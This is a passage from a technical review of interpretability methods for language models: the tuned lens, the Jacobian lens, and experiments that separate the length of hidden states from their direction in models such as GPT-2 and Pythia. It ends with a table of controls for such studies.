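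The training target also limits what the tuned lens can show. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because a map trained to reproduce the final Chinese answer could hide the English stage they wanted to study. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* reports that the lens misses an attention head whose output favours the answer only after a later feed-forward sublayer has processed it. An early tuned-lens prediction therefore shows that the output can be predicted well from the state, but it doesn't show that the model has already determined that output.

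### Splitting the correction into parts

The affine map combines several corrections that bear differently on the question of scale. A useful experiment would fit them separately on the same data, with the same loss. For GPT-2 small, the versions would be:

| Correction at layer l | Fitted numbers per layer | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar: divide all logits by τ_l | 1 | Overall confidence |
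| Offset: h_l + b_l | 768 | A component missing from, or shared by, all states |
| Gain: a_l ⊙ h_l | 768 | The relative sizes of coordinates |
| Full map: A_l h_l + b_l | 590,592 | All of these, plus rotation and mixing |

The scalar has to come after the final normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. Even there, it can't change which token ranks first, so one overall scale factor per layer can't explain any of the tuned lens's 6-point advantage in top-1 accuracy after layer 0. It could explain some of the advantage in KL divergence or perplexity, so the experiment should include those metrics too.

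If the offset and gain together recovered nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement, rotation would explain little of the failure in early layers. If they recovered almost none, the early states would differ from the late ones in ways that resizing and shifting coordinates can't fix. A rotation-only version would also help, because the full map has hundreds of times as many fitted parameters as the gain. Balogh compares only the logit lens with the full tuned lens.

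*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment, which fitted an offset and a gain at each layer but no rotation. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf looked at tasks, such as naming a country's capital, that a model could perform once a particular vector was added to its state, even though the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer before the vector was added. The lens counted as finding the answer if the right token was in its top ten more than 10 percent of the time. With the correction, it found the answer in 1 of 14 such cases, a task that asked for a word's first letter, where the rate rose from 4.7 to 12.8 percent.

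This is weak evidence that gain and offset hardly matter, because the test is a poor match for the question. If the logit lens fails even at the last layer, the unmodified model doesn't give the answer either. Nadaf trained the correction to reproduce the final state, so a perfect correction would reproduce that failure. The training also minimized squared distance to the final state, which gives high-variance coordinates the most weight regardless of their effect on the logits. The results are somewhat more informative for naming a word's broader category, a task the models could partly do. The best top-ten rate over all layers fell in four models and stayed the same in two, but this maximum can miss improvements at early layers.

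Nadaf also trained small nonlinear networks to read the answers from the states. The networks were tested on ten of the cases where the logit lens had failed, and they found the answer in five, after controlling for answers a network could guess without the input. For country capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1, the network had the right token in its top ten for 40 percent of test examples at layer 2, while the logit lens reached only 6 percent at its best layer. A state can evidently contain information that neither norm correction nor the unembedding reveals.

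### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns whichever map best predicts the output. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how the later layers respond to small changes in a state. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final state changes with one coordinate of h_l. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages these matrices over 1,000 prompts, over token positions, and over effects on the same and later positions. The average, J_l, replaces the layers above l:

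p_l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The normalization comes after J_l, so multiplying either the state or the whole matrix by a positive constant changes the reading only through ε. Norm growth therefore can't sharpen the reading directly, but it does affect the matrices that go into the average.

To see how, write a sublayer's update as G(n(h)), where n(h) = √d h/‖h‖ is the normalized state and G stands for everything the sublayer does with it. The gain is part of G. With ε and centring left out, the derivative of the normalized state is

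∂n/∂h = (√d / ‖h‖) (I − ĥ ĥᵀ)

where ĥ is the state's direction. The bracket removes any change along the state, because such a change alters only its length. What remains is inversely proportional to the norm. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian of the sublayer together with its residual connection:

I + (√d / ‖h‖) G′ (I − ĥ ĥᵀ)

If the state's norm is ten times as large, the sublayer therefore responds about a tenth as strongly to the same small perpendicular change. The first term, I, doesn't shrink, because the residual connection passes the change on in full. At fixed weights, a layer's Jacobian approaches the identity as the norm grows. In GPT2-XL, however, later layers also write larger updates from normalized inputs, which can offset the loss of sensitivity.

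Positions with small-norm states contribute larger corrections to the identity in the average than positions with large-norm states. A few coordinates may also dominate the early matrices, because a small change in the first token's state before massive activations appear can cause a large absolute change in those activations.

Even the corrected readings from the Jacobian lens are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of layers in the Claude models studied. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens finds more meaningful content than the logit lens, and in the last several layers the two agree closely. The early noise may mean that those layers hold little that is ready to be put into words, or that one average matrix poorly summarizes how later layers use their output.

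The 2026 GPT-2 test that measured the effect of bias removal also failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage. The logit lens ranked the model's eventual top token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. According to one account of the results, the median ranks at the remaining layer were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, effectively a tie. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, the task that should suit it best.

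This replication used far less data, with 30 text sequences at first and 150 in a later check, and GPT-2 is a model on which the logit lens works unusually well. In two basic tests, the code reproduced the logit lens when J_l was the identity, and its derivatives matched direct numerical estimates. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, and the largest entries in the fitted matrix involved two known outlier coordinates. Both findings are consistent with extreme states distorting the average, but the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens even after those positions were removed.

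Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why averaging can matter so much. The average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. For a direction v, they show that

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

where a(v) is the average size of the final state's response. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later token positions and across contexts. The lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent. In four open models, its leading directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions did.

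The theory also shows that a direction favoured by the lens can account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the variation in the states. Because a(v) measures absolute size, if a change and the stream both grow fivefold, a(v) includes that growth even though the change is no larger relative to the stream. Dividing each response by the stream's growth in the same context would show how much this matters.

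### Changing length and angle separately

Lenses change only how a researcher reads a state. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed the states themselves and let the model continue. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, so they made both kinds move the state by the same Euclidean distance δ. For a change in length, they multiplied the state by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random. For a change in angle, they kept the length and rotated the state in a random perpendicular direction by the angle θ that satisfies

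δ = ‖h‖ √(2(1 − cos θ))

They applied the changes to every token at layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, where states typically have norms of 15 to 25. For a norm of 20, δ = 1 is a 5 percent change in length or a rotation of 2.9 degrees. They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia, and the unmodified model had a loss of 4.107.

| Distance δ | Added loss from length | Added loss from angle | Ratio |
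|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

This order is expected for small changes under pre-normalization, because the next sublayer's input changes only if the state rotates. Length still matters indirectly, because the same update turns a longer state less, so a change in length at one layer becomes a small change in angle at the next. If a typical update in this model turns the state by 26 degrees, making the state 5 percent longer reduces the turn by about 1.2 degrees.

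One of the paper's repair experiments supports this account. Vardhan and Teja restored the original normalized inputs to the sublayers in layers 8 to 15, so those layers wrote their usual updates. This removed only 30 percent of the damage from length changes. Most of the rest presumably came from the altered balance between old content and new updates.

The rotations and rescalings were equal in size only when applied. For δ = 5, the rotated states had moved 35.9 from their original values by layer 15 and 123.8 by the last layer, compared with 12.7 and 38.9 for the rescaled states. Part of the extra damage from rotation reflects how the network amplifies random rotations. This is a real effect of direction, but it means the test does not compare changes of equal size throughout the network. Shrinking a state with a norm of 15 by a distance of 20 would also reverse its direction, so the δ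 = 20 row may not isolate the effect of length.

The result was reversed on sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, where length changes at δ = 5 lowered accuracy by 20.4 points and rotations lowered it by only 1.6. This is hard to reconcile with the loss, since the same rotations raised perplexity on ordinary text from about 61 to about 2,600. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. They found a correlation of 0.14 between the two, which corresponds to about 2 percent of the variance.

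They also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech. Accuracy was 82.3 percent with the full state, 81.6 percent with only its direction, and 29.7 percent with only its length, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. For this kind of information, dividing out the norm barely reduces accuracy.

The loss result also held in two other models. At δ = 2, rotations did 56.8 times as much damage as length changes in the larger Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B. The result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm. There, small length changes did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the reversal, but RMSNorm, like LayerNorm, removes length from each sublayer's input. Part of the reason could be that δ is a fixed distance. If TinyLlama's states are much shorter, the same δ is a larger relative change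 and might even flip some of them to the opposite direction. Setting δ as a fraction of each state's norm would test this.

These experiments test which changes disrupt later computation, not how well an early state decodes. Random rotations are also weak evidence about the effects of rotations toward the output tokens. Repeating the test at several depths with changes along the folded token directions would connect it more directly to late alignment.

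### Controls to report

A study that reads late improvement as a change in direction could report the following alongside its main result.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Norm at each layer, with the first token shown separately | How fast ordinary states grow |
| Exact decoding formula, with the last-layer reading compared with the model's output | Missing or repeated normalization |
| Ranks and probabilities, with and without any LayerNorm bias | Overall confidence and a default preference for common words |
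| Cosines that include the gain, next to a random baseline | Alignment apart from overall length |
| Results with outlier coordinates and the average state removed | Effects of a few coordinates or a shared offset |
| Orthogonal-update baseline, with a middle layer as a second target | Similarity that growth alone produces |
| Scalar, offset, gain and full-map corrections at each layer | The kind of mismatch between early states and the decoder |
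| Length and angle changes set relative to each state's norm | Whether later layers depend on length or direction |
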